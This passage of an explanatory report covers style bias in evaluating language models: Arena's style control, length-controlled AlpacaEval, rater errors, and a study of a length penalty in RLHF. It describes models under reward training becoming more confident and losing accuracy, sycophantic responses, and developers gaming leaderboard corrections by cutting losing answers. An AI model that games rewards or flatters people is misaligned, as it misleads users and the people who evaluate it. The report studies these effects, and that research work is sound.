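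Each model keeps its own strength, so the regression can estimate the effect of length from votes on the same two models. If A does better against B when its answer is much longer than when the answers are about equally long, the regression attributes the difference to length. LMSYS fitted the formula with different sets of features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
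| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure would beat an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. For lists, the figure is 51%. Without length in the formula, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, probably because long answers tend to have more lists and the coefficient then includes part of the effect of length.

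These small coefficients for formatting seem to conflict with Movva and colleagues' finding that headings, lists and bold text raised win rates on Arena by 19 points with length held constant. But Movva and colleagues treated all three as a single feature and left out questions with objectively correct answers. They also compared answers with and without the feature, which may be a bigger difference than one unit on LMSYS's scale.

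Suppose that model A beats model B in 60% of votes and that its answers are typically one unit longer. A 60% win rate has log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The adjustment subtracts a length effect of 0.25, which leaves 0.155, or a win rate of 54%. On Arena's scale, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 27. That 43-point drop is larger than the 29-point gap between first and tenth place in the November 2026 ranking.

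The adjustment moved some models a long way in LMSYS's overall ranking, in which models can share a rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS also names Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but applying both controls did not change its overall rank. On harder prompts, it moved from fourth to third.

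Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Arena (2025) found that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable across votes from April to July 2025. Scale AI, a data company, also uses style control in its own leaderboard, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

The same correction doesn't suit every kind of answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary formula by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

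In May 2026, Arena added two more terms when it began to count votes from ordinary chats it had turned into comparisons. Voters in those chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The changelog doesn't give the size of either effect, but the preference for the left shows that position can sway human voters as well as automated judges.

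### When the adjustment removes quality

Style control subtracts whatever tends to accompany length, including useful content that the formula doesn't measure. Let $\gamma$ be the effect of length itself on votes, $\kappa$ the effect of useful content, and $\delta$ the amount of extra useful content that comes with each unit of length. If the regression includes length but not content, the coefficient it gives to length is roughly

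$$\hat{\gamma} \approx \gamma + \kappa\delta$$

With invented values of 0.10 for $\gamma$, 0.5 for $\kappa$ and 0.3 for $\delta$, the estimate is 0.25, as in the example above. Only 0.10 of that is a preference for length. The fair adjustment would leave model A with log-odds of 0.305, a win rate of 58%. Full style control lowers the win rate to 54%, which removes almost 4 percentage points that came from better answers.

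LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It describes its analysis as observational and proposes randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. Yang and colleagues' reversed pairs show that even an experiment may not separate these effects from differences in quality, because a longer rewrite can contain better analysis.

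Correcting for tone raises the same difficulty. In a later analysis, Arena added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of each response to the formula, using a language model to judge tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which may mean that voters favour cheerfulness. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, and Arena suggests this is probably because users had typed requests such as "Roast me". When users ask for a harsh tone, adjusting for it penalises the model for following instructions.

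Style control can also correct too little. It adjusts only for the features in its formula, and estimates which answer voters would prefer if those features were equal. If voters miss a false claim in both long and short answers, adjusting for length doesn't correct that error.

Automated judges have a similar correction. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fitted a regression to the judge's choices, then used it to predict win rates with the difference in length set to zero. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers may still score lower because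 some left out useful information.

The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this increase is not strong (p = 0.07). Arena did not adjust its votes for style at the time, so a closer match suggests that the automated judge had favoured length more than voters did, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias.

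Dubois and colleagues' regression estimates a separate length effect for each model, so it needs both long and short answers from each one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this variation, and suggests prompting models for longer or shorter answers when it is missing. Arena's formula uses one length effect for all models, so it doesn't need the variation from every model, but it assumes that length sways voters equally whichever model wrote the answer.

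A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting short the answers on which its model did badly. The regression could then attribute those losses to length and wrongly raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues slightly limit the size of the length effect to discourage this.

### Changing the rating task

Evaluators can try to stop style from influencing votes by changing what raters see or do, instead of correcting for it statistically after people have voted.

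A model could rewrite both answers in plain prose of similar length before anyone compares them, but it might change the content too. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a rewrite meant only to add length also added a recommended amount of exercise. A rewrite might also delete a "probably" that correctly indicated uncertain evidence.

Rewriting answers to remove differences in style gets rid of a distraction, but even a perfect rewrite would have limited benefits if raters can't spot errors. Wu and Aji had people compare answers that were about equally long and fluent. The resulting scores imply that crowdworkers would choose a correct answer over one with major factual errors only 59% of the time.

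**Separating error-finding from preference.** Raters could list a response's errors before saying how much they like it. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. But this helps only with errors that people find. When Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to rate accuracy separately, the crowdworkers still gave short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost the same score.

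It may be better to have different people check a response's claims and rate its overall quality. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported extra contradictions in responses that were merely off-topic, so a bad overall impression can affect answers to a supposedly separate question. Someone who only checks claims and never sees the whole response would form less of an overall impression, though they might misjudge a claim without its context.

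Rubrics direct raters' attention to particular qualities, so their effect depends on the criteria. Giving points for thoroughness may reintroduce the bias toward longer answers, whereas asking raters whether a stated dose is correct directs them to check it. Yang and colleagues' trial with lawyers doesn't show whether rubrics reduce bias, because the better output was nearly always the longer one.

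**Expert raters.** Wu and Aji's graduate raters would choose the correct answer over one with major errors about 83% of the time, judging by their scores, compared with 59% for the crowdworkers. The graduates weren't specialists in the subjects, so the difference may come from care as much as from knowledge. The lawyers' results suggest that experts can still prefer longer answers.

**Giving raters more time** might reduce the bias. Raters in studies by Hosking and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues had little time and missed many errors, but the studies don't show whether the short time caused the misses. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign the same responses to raters with shorter and longer time limits, and pay them for the extra minutes, since they might otherwise finish early.

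**Fact-checking tools.** The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study could run code and search the web, yet they missed incorrect answers 39% of the time. The study had no comparison group without these tools, so it can't show how much they helped. An automatic checker that marks doubtful claims would save raters from searching, but it would also make errors.

Suppose a checker flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones (invented figures). In an answer with nine true claims and one false one, it raises 0.8 correct flags and 0.9 mistaken ones on average, so a flagged claim is false only 47% of the time. An answer with ten true claims gets at least one flag 65% of the time, so a rater who marks down every flagged answer would penalize most such answers even though they contain no errors. The flags are mainly useful for showing raters which claims to check, and a link to the source would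 make checking faster.

**AI critiques.** A language model can write a critique explaining what is wrong with a response, which could help raters who would understand an error once it was pointed out. But the critique is also fluent, model-written text, and raters may be no better at judging it than the response. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Those explanations defended answers rather than criticizing them, so the experiments didn't test critiques, but they suggest a similar risk. A fair test would include false critiques of correct answers and count how often raters believed them.

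### Reward bias substitution

Developers who train models on ratings can also correct the bias at that stage. They can change the labels, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed votes against refusals, or keep the labels and adjust the reward, for example by subtracting points for length.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that removing one feature from the reward can lead the model to exploit another. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, and features such as length, confidence and agreement are correlated, so penalising one changes how much reward the others earn.

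For example, suppose a hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" adds 10 tokens to an answer, and the developer subtracts 0.08 points per token. Hedged answers then lose an extra 0.8 points. With $\beta = 1$ in the earlier formula for RLHF, training multiplies the odds of a hedge by $e^{-0.8} = 0.45$. If half of the answers had a hedge before and nothing else changes, only 31% have one afterwards, so the length penalty also makes the model sound more confident.

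Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with a reward model and a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination between right and wrong answers by that confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
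| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both, rather than RLHF in general. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the correction had worked.

The experiment doesn't show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The penalty may also have cut reasoning that a small model needs to reach the right answer, which would be over-correction. Lamparth and colleagues' definition of harmful substitution requires only that another unwanted feature changes and true quality falls, not that one causes the other. The rise in confidence was modest, and the study used one small model and one reward model. No human raters took part, so the study doesn't show whether people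 would have noticed or been misled by the more confident wording.

The evidence that a length penalty makes models more sycophantic is weaker. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that an automated judge labelled as taking the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after the researchers accounted for the model and the prompt (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic responses. But in the training experiment, the penalty produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy.

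Standard checks can miss these side effects because they score a fixed set of responses, but training changes which responses the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or over-correction, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in the set. They construct four cases that have identical benchmark results and differ only in the starting model. After training, one correction succeeds, one succeeds with side effects, one moves the bias elsewhere, and one over-corrects.

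They also re-examined a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to different questions were pooled. Among answers to the same question, however, it overcorrected four of the models, which ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of these, the new correlation was stronger than the original one. This matters when a developer generates several answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest reward, because only differences among those answers affect the choice.

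Lamparth and colleagues propose comparing what the model writes after training with and without the correction. They recommend trying at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. None of the 30 published works on reward bias they surveyed reported everything they consider necessary to establish that a correction succeeded. The corrections may still have succeeded. Twelve of the works reported better quality in the trained model's outputs, but they didn't track enough other features to rule out side effects.

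The proposal's practical weakness is that it requires a measure of true quality. A program can provide that measure for mathematics, but for medical advice or harmfulness, developers often rely on human ratings, which may contain the same bias they are trying to remove.

### A safety evaluation with known harms

One way to address the bias is to test raters on responses whose harms specialists have already established. Researchers can do this by extending the direct test of polish outlined earlier, which keeps content fixed and varies style.

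Specialists would write a set of questions, each with a safe and a harmful answer that differ as little as possible. For example, one answer might tell a parent to give a medicine every six hours, and the other every two hours. A writer would produce each answer in several styles, such as plain, confident and bulleted. Padding could be another style, but it should be varied separately from tone so that the evaluators can tell their effects apart.

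Other specialists, who haven't seen the original answers, would list the claims in each version and judge how dangerous that version would be to follow. If the versions differ in either respect, the evaluators should rewrite or discard them. This check matters most for tone, because changing the tone can also change the advice. "Every two hours, but check the label" may be safer than "every two hours", so raters who treat it as safer may be right.

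Each rater would see only one version of each question, chosen at random, and mark it as harmful or safe. They would also highlight the passage that worried them, since a rater can flag a dangerous answer because of a harmless sentence. Researchers should mix the test responses with ordinary ones, because raters who know that half the responses are harmful may read more suspiciously than usual.

The evaluators would then report misses and false alarms for each style. The results below are invented, with 200 judgments of harmful responses and 1,000 of safe ones per style:

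| Style | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Discrimination ($d'$) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Confident | 35% | 10% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Bulleted | 28% | 6% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

In this example, a confident tone makes it harder for raters to tell harmful responses from safe ones, while bullets make them more reluctant to flag any response. If the judgments are independent, the 15-point rise in misses for confident responses has a margin of error of about 9 points. The 4-point drop in false alarms for bulleted responses has a margin of about 2 points. With only 200 safe responses per style, that margin would have been about 5 points, too wide to distinguish the drop from no change.

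These rates can also correct an evaluation of a real model. If raters flag a share $f$ of its responses, the estimated share that is truly harmful is

$$p = \frac{f - F}{H - F}$$

where $H$ is the share of harmful responses that raters flag in the test and $F$ the share of safe ones. Suppose raters flag 20% of the responses from each of two models, one plain and one confident. The estimate is 14% for the plain model and 18% for the confident one, although their raw results are identical. The correction works only if the planted harms are about as easy to spot as the model's own. If a model's real errors are subtler, it will still make the model look too safe.

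Evaluators could use the same responses to test the changes to the rating task, by randomly giving some raters more time, a rubric or an AI critique and comparing their results with those of raters who work as usual. If a critique cut misses among confident responses from 35% to 20% but raised false alarms from 10% to 21%, it would have left discrimination almost unchanged and mainly made raters more willing to flag errors.
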